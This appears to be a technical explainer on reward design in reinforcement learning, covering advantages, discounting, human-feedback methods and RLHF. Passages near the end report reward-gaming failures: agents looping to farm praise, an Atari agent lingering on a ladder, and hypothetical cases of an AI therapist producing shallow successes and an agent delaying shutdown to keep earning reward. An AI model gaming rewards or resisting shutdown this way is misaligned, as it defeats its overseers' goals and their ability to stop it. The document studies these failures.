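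Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, use the lemma to prove that the advantages of any policy μ are a valid reward for an agent that still counts later steps. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, the return of μ, so the optimal policies stay the same. Their agents act for a fixed number of steps without discounting. Action values don't have this guarantee. In one of their problems, where the total reward on any path lies between 0 and 1, an agent that maximizes the sum of a policy's action values loses at least 1/3 of a unit of return. The designer can therefore compute the advantages from a bad policy's values if the agent keeps the original discount factor, and needs an optimal policy's values only if the agent stops looking ahead.

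### How small losses add up

If a policy's expected shortfall is at most ε in every state it visits, its regret is at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

The bound is 10ε for γ = 0.9 and 100ε for γ = 0.99. Waiting forever in Later has a shortfall of 0.3 at every step and a regret of 0.3/0.1 = 3. This meets the bound exactly, so no smaller bound can hold for all problems.

In the other direction, if a policy's regret is at most ε from every state, its shortfall is also at most ε in every state, because the current shortfall is one of the terms in the regret. A policy that is nearly optimal everywhere in the original problem is therefore at least as close to optimal in the zero-discount reformulation. Going from the reformulation back to the original, a policy's distance from optimal can grow by a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ).

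The same argument shows what happens when the designer can only estimate Q*. Suppose that no estimate is off by more than δ. A greedy agent prefers a worse action b to a best action a only if b's estimate is at least as high. In the worst case, the estimate for b is δ too high and the estimate for a is δ too low, so the true gap between them is at most 2δ. This bounds the shortfall at each step, and the regret is therefore at most

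2δ/(1 − γ)

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved this bound differently, by considering the state where the loss is largest. In the Start/Later problem, the loss can equal the bound. If Collect and Wait are both estimated at 2.85, each estimate is off by 0.15. An agent that breaks the tie in favor of Wait never collects and loses 3, which equals 2 × 0.15/0.1.

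For an agent that looks one step ahead with estimated state values, Singh and Yee give a bound of 2γε/(1 − γ), where ε is now the largest error in a state's value. The extra γ appears because the agent discounts the value of the next state. If the estimated reward for each action can also be off by up to α, the bound rises to (2γε + 2α)/(1 − γ). In the earlier example of an agent that waits because the designer overestimates the value of Later, the loss reaches only half of the first bound, because the value of ending the process is known to be 0 and only the other option can have an error.

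A designer who doesn't know Q* or V* can't calculate the errors in these formulas, but can bound them by running one more sweep of value iteration and measuring how much the estimated state values change. Singh and Yee cite a 1971 result by Porteus that the largest error is at most the largest change divided by 1 − γ. This makes the guarantee usable but weak. With γ = 0.9, a largest change of 0.01 allows an error of up to 0.1 and a loss of up to 1.8, which is more than half of the best possible return from Later.

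A small average error protects less than a small worst-case error. Suppose a designer tests decisions in Start 99% of the time and in Later 1%. Investing and then waiting forever has an average shortfall of 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 on this test, but its regret from Start is 2.7 because the policy spends nearly all its time in Later, where it makes its mistakes. Jia and colleagues' bound for estimated advantages includes a factor for this mismatch, the largest ratio of how often some policy takes an action in a state to how often that state-action pair occurs in the data. For a related reason, Kakade and Langford recommend starting training episodes from a wide spread of states.

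Singh and Yee warn that a policy with a small loss can still fail at the task. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal after 50 steps, that reward is worth about 0.005 at the start when γ is 0.9. A policy that never reaches the goal therefore has a loss of only about 0.005, which can easily fall within the bound.

### Which changes of reward preserve which properties

Skalse and colleagues classify changes of reward by what they leave unchanged in a fixed environment with a fixed discount factor. One such change is potential-based shaping. Another, which they call S'-redistribution, moves reward between an action's possible next states while keeping the action's average reward the same. For example, if Invest reaches Later half the time, replacing a reward of 2.7 or 0, depending on the next state, with 1.35 in both cases is a redistribution.

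They left open which changes preserve the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled this case. Together, the results are:

| What stays the same | Changes of reward that preserve it |
|---|---|
| All optimal action values | Redistribution |
| A softmax agent's choice probabilities | Redistribution and shaping |
| The ranking of all policies | Redistribution, shaping and multiplication by a positive number |
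| The set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |

A softmax agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), as in the earlier models of human choice. The lists in the table are complete, so any change of reward that isn't a combination of the listed operations will alter the property in question. Each row permits everything in the row above it and more.

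Doubling every reward in the Start/Later problem keeps the ranking the same but doubles all losses, which illustrates the difference between the second and third rows. A softmax agent with λ = 1 that invests 85% of the time with the original rewards invests 97% of the time with the doubled ones. The last row allows much larger changes, as in the earlier recipe for constructing a reward that fits a policy.

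Using A* as the reward and keeping γ combines shaping with redistribution, because A* averages over the possible next states. It therefore preserves everything in the table except the action values, which shift by V*(s). The classification does not cover setting γ to 0, because it compares rewards under a single discount factor above 0.

The zero-discount reformulation can preserve the best policies but change the order of the rest, which shaping never does. Jenner and colleagues prove that an added reward which preserves the optimal policies for every possible original reward must also preserve the whole ranking. If the original reward is 0 everywhere, all policies are optimal. They must remain optimal after the addition, so the added reward has to give every policy the same return. Adding the same amount to every policy's return can't change their order, whatever the original reward was.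 This result doesn't apply to the zero-discount reformulation because the designer makes a new folded reward for each problem and also changes γ.

The classification also explains why an observer can learn more from random choices than from perfect ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) points out that any reward that fits a softmax agent's choices must rank all policies correctly, provided the observer's model of the agent is right. Skalse and Abate show that the ranking stays correct even if the observer assumes the wrong λ, because the error only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number.

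An error in the discount factor does more damage. Skalse and Abate prove that if an inference method can't distinguish rewards that differ by shaping, a wrong γ removes the guarantee that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies. The only exception is an environment where actions never affect the next state. They found this surprising because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily. Their result concerns exact agreement, and they expect a small error in γ to do less harm. But the step from 0.9 to 0 is large, and an observer who infers a folded reward under γ = 0 can't safely use it with another discount factor.

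### When a randomized agent behaves the same

Whether a reformulation reproduces an agent's random choices depends on how the agent makes them. The easiest case is an agent that picks a best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks any action at random. Its behavior depends only on which actions are best, so any reward that preserves them, including ties, reproduces that behavior.

For an ordinary softmax agent, the reward must also preserve the gaps between action values. If the agent applies softmax to Q*, using Q* or A* as the reward with γ = 0 reproduces its behavior exactly, because subtracting V*(s) from every action's score in a state doesn't change the probabilities. With λ = 1, the agent chooses Take 15% of the time in Start and Wait 43% of the time in Later. With a reward of 1 for the best actions and 0 for the others, both figures become 27%, because both mistakes now lose the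 same amount of reward.

The match fails if the agent plans for its own randomness, as Cao and colleagues' agents do when they count future bonuses for varied choices. In Later, this makes waiting more attractive, because the agent will get to choose again. With λ = 1 and no bonus after the process ends, the value of Later satisfies

V = log[exp(3) + exp(0.9V)]

The solution is about 4.09. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 4.09 = 3.68 and collecting is worth 3, so the agent waits 66% of the time. Skalse and Abate mention that such agents may often choose actions that are not optimal for the reward alone.

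With λ = 1, the two types of agent wait in Later with the following probabilities:

| Reward and discount factor | Ordinary softmax agent | Agent with a bonus for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward, γ = 0.9 | 43% | 66% |
| A*, γ = 0.9 | 43% | 66% |
| Q* or A*, γ = 0 | 43% | 43% |
| Action values that include the bonus, γ = 0 | 66% | 66% |

Using A* as the reward with the original γ reproduces both agents because it is a form of shaping. With γ = 0, the agent that values variety no longer counts future bonuses, so the designer has to replace Q* with action values that include them, as in the static version of the econometric logit model.

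A folded reward works only for the λ that the designer assumed. With the original reward, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.2, the agent that values variety waits in Later 22% of the time. If its reward is instead the action values calculated for λ = 1, with γ = 0, it waits 97% of the time. A fully greedy agent with the same folded rewards always waits and never collects, because the reward is 3.68 for waiting and 3 for collecting.

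## Feedback that already contains long-run value

In the constructions so far, someone calculates or guesses the long-run values, or works backwards from a policy. Folded rewards also arise unplanned, because people who judge an agent's actions usually think about where those actions lead. A person training a dog to reach a goal praises it for turning the right way, long before it arrives. Such praise already reflects the action's long-run value, so an agent that learns from it may do worse if it also looks ahead.

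### TAMER and the attentive trainer

Researchers encountered this problem when they first let ordinary people train learning agents. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", a person watches the agent and sends positive or negative signals, for example by pressing keys. The agent fits a model H(s,a) that predicts the person's feedback for each action in each state, and takes the action with the highest prediction. It has no other reward and does not add up future feedback, so its discount factor is 0.

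*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), a follow-up paper, explains this choice. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has to work out which of its earlier actions deserve credit for a late reward. An attentive trainer has already done this, because the trainer considers an action's long-term effects and responds within a moment of seeing it. The feedback therefore labels recent behavior directly, and the agent can learn from it through supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict labels from examples. Knox and Stone add that planning ahead with H as the reward would be unnecessary computation, since H already defines a policy. The trainer's numbers don't have to be accurate, as long as they put the actions in each state in the right order.

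In Tetris, the 2008 agents cleared more than 50 lines on average by their third game, an order of magnitude faster than the best agents that learned without a trainer. But according to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm outperforms TAMER in the long run, and TAMER fails to learn as environments become more complex. It tends to forget what it has learned when similar states receive different feedback.

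### What happens when the agent adds up human feedback

A designer could instead treat the trainer's signals as ordinary rewards and let the agent maximize their sum. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone were the first to point out that nearly all earlier systems of this kind had used unusually low discount factors, mostly between 0.7 and 0.9. One system used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so feedback one second away had a weight of about 0.13.

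Knox and Stone's explanation starts with the fact that people praise more than they punish. In two earlier TAMER experiments, 45 of the 46 trainers gave more positive than negative feedback in total, including trainers whose Tetris agents cleared almost no lines. In most tasks, an agent can also return to a state it has left, for example by walking in a circle. If the predicted feedback around some circle adds up to more than zero, an agent with γ = 1 can collect an unlimited amount by going round forever, while reaching the goal ends the episode and the feedback with it. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. The bicycle that rode in circles had the same problem, although its bonus came from a programmer rather than from a trainer's feedback.

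They tested the explanation in two experiments. The first used models of the feedback from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley. New agents learned from these models with discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents were still learning from the feedback. With every model, they collected more predicted feedback per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, but did worse at the task.

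These 19 people had trained agents with γ = 0, and they might have given different feedback to agents that looked ahead. So in the second experiment, 42 people trained an agent that already used the discount factor being tested, in a 30-cell grid. Success still fell as the discount factor rose. The difference from γ = 0 was statistically significant for γ = 0.9 and γ = 1 but not for γ = 0.7. Of the 42 learned feedback models, 35 contained at least one circuit with a positive total.

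The result depends on the episode ending at the goal. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, repeated the grid experiment with one change: when the agent reached the goal, it moved back to the start and its future feedback continued to count. Performance was generally high for every discount factor below 1. Reaching the goal no longer ended the praise, so the agent had less reason to avoid the goal. They describe the agent with γ = 0.99 as the first to learn successfully from human feedback while looking far ahead. But the grid was small enough for the agent to recompute the value of every cell many times between steps. When agents mostly updated the values of nearby states, as they would have to in a larger problem, performance fell again, apparently because of the same surplus of praise.

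### COACH and feedback that depends on the learner

TAMER assumes that a trainer has a fixed opinion of each action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that this is often false. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain cells, and to rate every step on a scale from −50 to 50. The researchers had programmed the dog's behavior in advance. In the third and last episode, the dog avoided the forbidden cells but took a detour in every group. In the first two episodes, its behavior was worse, the same or better, depending on the group.

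For the first step of the last episode, the average ratings were:

| Dog's earlier behavior | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Walked through the forbidden cells | 9.8 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 |
| Took the shortest allowed route | −10.8 |

People praised the step when it improved on what the dog usually did and criticized it otherwise. The positive average in the first row is barely statistically significant, but its difference from the other two averages is clearer.

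An advantage over the learner's current policy behaves the same way. Suppose three actions in a state have long-run values of 1, 2 and 3. If the agent almost always picks the worst, the middle action's advantage is about 1. Once the agent has learned to pick the best, that advantage falls to about −1. The best action's advantage shrinks towards 0 as the agent adopts it, which matches another common observation, that trainers give plenty of feedback early on and very little later. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) recounts this pattern from several TAMER studies. Fatigue could also explain the decline, but not why the dog's trainers changed from praise to criticism.

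MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm around this interpretation and called it COACH, for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". After each action, it changes the numbers that define the policy by

learning rate × feedback × gradient of log π(a|s)

so an action becomes more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback. If the feedback equals the current policy's advantage on average, these small changes climb towards a policy with a higher discounted return, and the process converges to a local optimum. The agent doesn't have to estimate any long-run values, because the trainer does it.

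Unlike Q* or A*, this feedback changes as the agent learns, and the method depends on that. In the Start/Later problem, investing has an advantage of −1 over the policy that takes the 1 and would wait in Later, so an agent that only maximized this first advantage would never invest. A COACH agent occasionally tries every action, so it also visits Later, where it gets positive feedback for collecting. Once the agent learns to collect, the trainer's feedback for investing rises to 2.7 − 1 = 1.7, and the agent learns to invest.

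### Three learners and three kinds of feedback

A designer can't be sure in advance which kind of feedback a trainer will give. Shah, Halpern and colleagues compared three kinds in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021). Reward feedback is the immediate reward and excludes future rewards. Policy feedback is 1 if the action is the one the trainer has in mind and 0 otherwise. Advantage feedback is the action's advantage over the agent's current policy.

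Researchers tested TAMER, Q-learning and E-COACH, a variant of COACH, on a 10 × 10 grid. They ran each algorithm ten times with each kind of feedback, for 150 episodes per run. A program gave the feedback instead of a person.

| Feedback | TAMER | Q-learning | E-COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Poor | Good | Good |
| Policy | Good | Good | Good |
| Advantage over the current policy | Had difficulty | Good | Good |

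TAMER fails with reward feedback because neither the trainer nor the agent accounts for the future. It is less certain that TAMER struggles with advantage feedback. Shah and colleagues note that it did well with advantages in other experiments, and they argue that acting greedily should work if the agent can keep up with the changing feedback. Q-learning's success with advantages is also only an empirical result, since its rewards change whenever its policy does and they had no proof that it converges.

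E-COACH provably converges with all three kinds of feedback. It differs from COACH mainly in multiplying the feedback at step t by γᵗ. Without this factor, COACH treats reward feedback as if γ were 1. In one example, going left is better than going right only if γ is above about 0.6, so an agent that ignores the discount can choose the wrong direction.

Shah and colleagues' argument for policy feedback can fail for a far-sighted agent when some actions end the episode. They reason that always following the trainer's policy earns 1 at every step forever, which no other behavior can match. This is the same 0-or-1 reward that fits any policy at γ = 0, so the earlier problem with episode-ending actions applies here too. The trainer can avoid it by giving 0 for agreement and −1 for disagreement.

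Shah and colleagues cite behavioral research from 2019 which found that human trainers do not typically give one-step reward, the kind of feedback Q-learning is designed to use.

### Learning an advantage from comparisons

Since about 2017, researchers have mostly replaced running feedback with comparisons. A person sees two short segments of behavior and says which is better, and an algorithm fits a reward function to many such answers. The usual model assumes that people add up the rewards within each segment and prefer the higher total, with some noise:

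probability of preferring the first segment = 1 / (1 + exp(total of second − total of first))

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines what happens if people judge the segments by regret instead. Suppose an agent trying to reach a goal gets a reward of −1 for every step, and one two-step segment moves towards the goal while another moves away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so under the usual model people would be indifferent. The first segment has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because the agent has used two steps and needs two more to get back to where it started. If people judge by regret, they prefer the first about 98% of the time. In earlier work, Knox and other colleagues found that the regret model fits real people's choices better.

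The regret of a segment is minus the sum of its optimal advantages. The two models therefore have the same formula, with r in one and A* in the other, and the same procedure fits both. A researcher who fits a "reward function" to regret-based choices has estimated A*. The right way to use it is to pick the action with the highest estimate in each state. A researcher who mistakes it for a reward will instead run a reinforcement learning algorithm to maximize its sum over time.

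With the exact A*, both uses lead to the same optimal policies, apart from possible ties, because the highest reward in every state is 0. Knox and colleagues tested what happens with estimates of A* in small, randomly generated grid worlds, with rewards or penalties in some cells and one or more cells that end the episode. A program that followed the regret model produced all the preferences, so the experiments show what follows if people judge by regret but can't show whether they do.

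The first test covered 90 small grids. After the researchers shifted the estimates so that the maximum in every state was 0 again, the greedy agent and the agent that treated the estimates as rewards performed identically, as the theory predicts.

They compared the two agents without this correction in 1,080 runs, combining the 90 grids with datasets of 10, 100 or 1,000 preferences, segments of one or two steps, and preferences with or without noise. The agents' performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, Knox and colleagues could predict which agent would do better from the highest total estimate along any path that begins and ends in the same state. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal and their performance differed by less than 0.1 on a standardized scale.

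The low number of differences is reassuring, but these grids had at most ten cells. Another experiment supports the idea that A* makes learning easier. In 100 larger grids, Q-learning learned faster with the estimated advantages as its reward than with the true reward, and faster still with the exact A*. The greedy agent doesn't need this learning, though, because it can act on the estimates immediately.

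### Why small errors affect whether the episode ends

The loop matters because the researchers assumed almost no discounting. If the highest total around a loop is positive, an agent that adds up the estimates can go round it forever instead of ending the episode. If every loop has a negative total, continuing forever is infinitely bad, so the agent always ends the episode. The greedy agent doesn't add up the estimates, so it has neither bias. It therefore does better when a positive loop keeps the other agent from a goal it should reach, or when negative loops make it stop in a task where it should continue. In the opposite cases, the other agent's bias favors the right behavior and can compensate for mistakes that the greedy agent would make.

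The size of error needed to create this bias depends on the task. Without discounting or random transitions, each optimal advantage is the reward plus the next state's value minus the current state's value. Around a loop these values cancel, so the exact advantages add up to the original rewards. If each step has a reward of −1, going forward and back totals −2, so the errors must add up to more than 2 before the loop's estimated total is positive. When waiting has a reward of 0, any positive error is enough. In an undiscounted version of Later, Wait and Collect both have an optimal advantage of 0. Suppose the estimates are 0.01 for Wait and 0.05 for Collect. The greedy agent collects. The far-sighted agent keeps waiting, because five waits already add up to 0.05 and each further wait adds another 0.01.

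Comparisons between segments of equal length don't correct an error that shifts every estimate by the same amount. If both segments have three steps, adding 0.4 to every estimate adds 1.2 to both totals and leaves the predicted preference unchanged. The data therefore fix the differences between the estimates but not their overall level, which determines whether a longer episode looks better or worse.

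As a remedy, Knox and colleagues suggest keeping segments that extend past the end of an episode, which researchers normally discard. They fill the remaining steps with transitions from the end state to itself, which have a reward of 0. Suppose one segment collects a reward and then spends two steps in the end state, while another consists of three good steps in an episode that continues. Both have a regret of 0, so people should choose each half the time. If every estimate outside the end state is 0.4 too high, the totals are 0.4 and 1.2, and the model predicts that people choose the continuing segment 69% of the time. This is more often than people choose it in the data, so fitting the model lowers the estimates.

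In 30 random grids, including these transitions moved the highest estimate in each state closer to 0. The effect was larger with more data, though the estimate did not reach exactly 0. The agent that treated the estimates as rewards performed poorly without the transitions and much better with them. The greedy agent did about equally well either way.

The researchers prefer this remedy to subtracting the maximum directly, because subtraction can change the best policy if people were actually judging by total reward. They still warn against relying on this remedy, since the agent often keeps an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the episode.

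### Language models as a one-step problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on the same comparisons. Developers used it to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. People compare two responses to the same prompt, a model learns from these comparisons to score responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. In MDP terms, the state is the conversation so far and the action is a complete response.

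The systems from 2019 to 2023 that Knox and colleagues discuss train a language model to maximize the score of its current response alone, even though the conversation can continue afterward. The discount factor is therefore effectively 0. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward in the ordinary sense, because rewards are supposed to add up over a conversation, and ignoring the later ones normally changes which action is best.

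The developer can't use the comparisons to choose a discount factor either. Each segment contains a single action, whose reward has weight γ⁰ = 1 whatever γ is. The learned score is therefore the same for every discount factor, even though the best policy for that score usually depends on γ.

If people judge responses by regret, the score estimates the optimal advantage. The difficulty then disappears, because choosing the response with the highest advantage is the correct way to use an advantage function and requires no assumption about γ. The program is the same under both interpretations, so Knox and colleagues are explaining why an existing method works, not proposing a new one.

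Whether the explanation is right depends on what people consider when they compare responses. Suppose a user asks for help with a tax form without saying which country they live in, and one response guesses the country while the other asks. A person who thinks about the rest of the conversation may prefer the question, and a model trained with γ = 0 then learns to ask. A person who judges only how much the response has helped so far prefers the guess, and the model learns to guess. The score includes long-run value only to the extent that people foresee it, and the experiments with synthetic preferences don't measure how much people foresee.

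The interpretation also matters to a developer who wants to train over whole conversations. If the score is an advantage, raising γ and adding up the scores makes their level matter again, and the problem is worse than in the grid worlds. People who only compare responses to the same prompt would give the same answers if every response scored 5 points higher, and this offset can differ from prompt to prompt. The offsets have no effect when γ = 0, but an agent that adds up scores over several turns could gain by steering the conversation towards prompts with high offsets, or by making it longer.

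These systems also have a second discount factor, which is easy to confuse with the first. A language model writes its response in tokens (words or parts of words), and developers often treat this as a separate sequential problem. The model receives a reward of 0 for every token until the last one, when it receives the score for the whole response. The algorithm has to look ahead within the response, because otherwise only the last token would matter. A model can therefore be far-sighted about its tokens even if it is trained without regard to anything that happens after the response.

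### Rewards for individual steps and tokens

More recent work studies this question within a single response. When a model solves a mathematics problem in several steps, a developer can reward only the final answer or reward every step. Step rewards give the model more information, but their effect depends on whether they are values or advantages. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's 2025 result on advantages and action values applies directly, because they were studying this choice.

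Writing text is a simple, deterministic MDP. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and an action adds a token or a step to it. If the only true reward is 1 for a correct final answer, the value of a partial solution is the probability that it leads to a correct answer. A developer can estimate this probability by having the model finish the solution many times and calculating the fraction of correct answers. The advantage of a step is the probability after it minus the probability before it.

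If the developer uses the probabilities of success as step rewards and the model maximizes their sum, a ten-step solution with a 60% chance of success at every step gets a total of 6, while a three-step solution with a 90% chance gets 2.7. The model learns to write more steps because each one counts the same expected success again. With advantages as rewards, a step that doesn't change the probability of success gets 0. The rewards over the whole solution add up to the final result minus the initial probability of success, so adding steps doesn't by itself increase the total.

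Advantages leave another choice, which is whose probability of success to use. Suppose that a problem has two methods. The current model starts with each of them half the time, and it succeeds 60% of the time with the first method and 20% with the second, so its overall rate is 40%. With better work in the later steps, the second method would succeed 90% of the time, while the first can't improve. The step rewards are as follows:

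| First step | Advantage for the current model | Later advantages if the model then works as well as possible | Total | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First method | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Second method | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |

A model that considers only the reward for its first step chooses the first method if the rewards come from the current model's success rates, and the second if they are optimal advantages. A model that adds up its rewards chooses the second method in either case, provided it can discover how to do the later steps well. Measured success rates are therefore a safe basis for step rewards when training still accounts for rewards through the end of the solution. A developer who wants to train each step separately needs estimates of how well the best possible continuation would do, or must keep remeasuring as the model improves, as COACH's trainers do.

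Token-level rewards work the same way, with much smaller steps. Most tokens hardly change the probability of success, so their advantages are close to 0 and estimation errors can easily exceed the differences that matter.

### Mixing a little value into the reward

An advantage is safe to add up because it subtracts the value of the current state. Without that subtraction, including even a small amount of the value in the reward can be harmful. Marklund and colleagues studied this in a 2025 paper, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, using the three-state environment mentioned earlier, where an agent has to pass through an instrumental state to reach a goal.

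They say that a learned reward r̂ conflates reward and value if, for some positive number c and some number k,

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

where r is the true reward and β is greater than 0 and at most 1. They call β the degree of conflation. The numbers c and k are there because rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it doesn't affect which policy has the highest average reward per step. For the same reason, V* here measures how much more total reward the agent can expect from a state than the best long-run average would give it, and only the differences between states matter.

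The agent can stay in the common state or try to move on, which succeeds with probability ε at each step. In the instrumental state, it can stay or move to the goal, which then returns it to the common state. The true rewards are 0, −1 and M. An agent that always moves has an average reward of

ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε)

which is the best possible. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.97, and a conflation of 3% has the following effect:

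| State | True reward | V* (common state set to 0) | Learned reward, β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 97.1 | 1.94 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.97 |

The learned reward for the goal is almost exactly right, and the one for the instrumental state is off by only 3 in a problem where rewards go up to 100. But an agent that keeps moving spends less than 1% of its time at the goal, so its average learned reward is about 1.00. Staying in the instrumental state gives a learned reward of 1.94 every step. So the agent stays, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest any policy can get.

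In this example, the failure begins when β is about 2%. The threshold is roughly ε + 1/M, so with M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001 it falls to about 0.2%. A larger M and a smaller ε bring the threshold as close to 0 as we like, which is why the theorem by Marklund and colleagues holds for any fixed degree of conflation.

The same learned reward would work for an agent that looks only at the next state. From the instrumental state, that agent moves to the goal because the goal gives 99.97 and staying gives 1.94. From the common state, it prefers a chance of 1.94 to a certain 0. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, it behaves perfectly for any β above about 1%, because below that the instrumental state has a lower reward than the common one. The far-sighted agent, which maximizes a long-run average, fails for any β above about 2%. Including more long-run value in the reward therefore helps the one-step agent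 but hurts the far-sighted one.

Marklund and colleagues also show how ordinary reward learning can produce such a function. In their model, a person comparing two segments considers the rewards in each segment plus the value of its last state. The learning algorithm assumes that the person considers only the rewards. If the comparisons are between single transitions from the same state, and together they connect all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward is V* plus a constant. This is complete conflation, with β = 1. In the three-state environment, the agent that maximizes its average learned reward then always gets a true average of −1 if

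M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

With ε = 0.01, any M above about 1.01 is enough. Longer segments contain more of the true reward, so the learned function becomes a mixture of reward and value.

Knox and colleagues reach a milder conclusion from a similar kind of human judgment because their learned function scores actions. It can therefore represent A*, which is negative when the agent fails to use a good position. The function in the three-state example scores only states, so it has to attach the value to the state itself, and the agent can collect that value again at every step it spends there.

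The theorems apply only to this one environment, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition to be too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V*. They point to a case outside the theory, a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues in which agents learned to play Atari games from rewards fitted to human judgments. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. It could keep collecting the reward for being about to succeed, whereas completing the level would have ended the game.

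Their other examples are hypothetical. An AI therapist that learns from transcripts of good therapy might value a patient's first short success in resisting a compulsion, and keep producing short successes without curing the patient. An agent whose users want it to shut down might earn some reward for each step towards shutting down, and stay on to keep taking such steps. A developer who noticed either behavior could correct that reward, but the same learning method could then overvalue some other intermediate step.

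## What happens when the environment changes

The comparisons so far have assumed that the transition probabilities stay the same. The Bellman equation for Q* includes these probabilities and the discount factor γ, so a table of Q* or A* values is correct only for the environment and γ that the designer used to calculate it. The original reward depends on neither the probabilities nor γ, so an agent that still has it can plan again when either changes.

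Suppose interruptions become more likely in the Start/Later problem, and the appropriate discount factor γ falls from 0.9 to 0.3. With the original rewards, investing is now worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, which is less than the 1 from taking, so the agent should choose Take. An agent rewarded with the old Q* values still compares 2.7 with 1 and invests.

### Two changes to the Start/Later problem

Now keep γ at 0.9 and change the transitions in one of two ways. In change A, Invest leads to Later with a probability of only 0.2, and otherwise the process ends with no reward. In change B, Invest works as before, but Collect succeeds with a probability of only 0.2, and a failed attempt ends the process with no reward. (The reward of 3 therefore belongs to a successful collection, not to the attempt.)

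In change A, investing is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 3 = 0.54. In change B, Later is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so investing is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Take still gives a reward of 1, so it is now the right choice in both cases.

An agent with γ = 0 and the old Q* table chooses Invest both times, because the table still gives 2.7 for Invest and 1 for Take. More experience doesn't help, because the agent receives 2.7 every time it invests, even when the process ends right after. The old A* table fails too, even if the agent keeps a discount factor of 0.9, because it still gives 0 for Invest and Collect and −1.7 for Take.

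The designer can instead calculate the reward after each step, from the state the agent actually reaches:

new reward = r + 0.9V*(s') − V*(s)

Here r is the original reward for that step, and V* still comes from the old environment, with 2.7 for Start and 3 for Later. In the old environment, this reward always equals A*. In the new ones, it can also take values that never occurred before:

| Action and outcome | Reward |
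|---|---|
| Take | 1 − 2.7 = −1.7 |
| Invest, reaching Later | 2.7 − 2.7 = 0 |
| Invest, ending the process | 0 − 2.7 = −2.7 |
| Collect, successful | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Collect, failed | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Wait | 2.7 − 3 = −0.3 |

An agent with a discount factor of 0 now gets change A right. Investing has an average reward of 0.8 × (−2.7) = −2.16, which is worse than −1.7, so the agent chooses Take.

The same agent gets change B wrong. Investing still leads to Later and has a reward of 0, so the agent invests. In Later, collecting has an average reward of 0.8 × (−3) = −2.4 and waiting has a reward of −0.3, so the agent waits forever and earns nothing. It does worse than the agent with the old Q* table, which tries to collect.

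If the agent keeps its discount factor of 0.9, the same reward works in both environments. In change B, collecting in Later is worth −2.4 and waiting forever is worth −3, so the agent would collect. Investing is therefore worth 0.9 × (−2.4) = −2.16, and the agent chooses Take. The shaping theorem holds for any transition probabilities, so using the outdated V* as the potential doesn't change which policy is optimal.

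| Reward | Agent's discount factor | Behavior and original return, change A | Behavior and original return, change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | Take, 1 | Take, 1 |
| Old Q* table | 0 | Invest and collect, 0.54 | Invest and collect, 0.54 |
| Old A* table | 0 or 0.9 | Invest and collect, 0.54 | Invest and collect, 0.54 |
| r + 0.9V*(s') − V*(s) | 0 | Take, 1 | Invest and wait, 0 |
| r + 0.9V*(s') − V*(s) | 0.9 | Take, 1 | Take, 1 |

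### How much replanning each form keeps

An agent that reads its rewards from a stored table cannot replan when the environment changes. If the reward is instead calculated from the actual next state and the discount factor is 0, the agent can replan one step ahead. It responds to new probabilities for its next state but relies on old values for everything after that. With the original discount factor, the agent can replan completely.

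Intermediate amounts of foresight may not be enough. In change B, the agent chooses Take only if its discount factor is above 0.85. An agent that plans a fixed number of steps at γ = 0.9, and uses the old values after that, has to look at least 11 steps ahead to choose Take. With a shorter plan, it expects to lose little by investing and then waiting, because it still counts the old value of Later at the end of the plan.

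A designer who knows the old γ and the old transitions can use the earlier formula to recover each action's average reward from the Q* table. But the designer can't learn from the old environment what reward a failed collection should get, because Collect never failed there.

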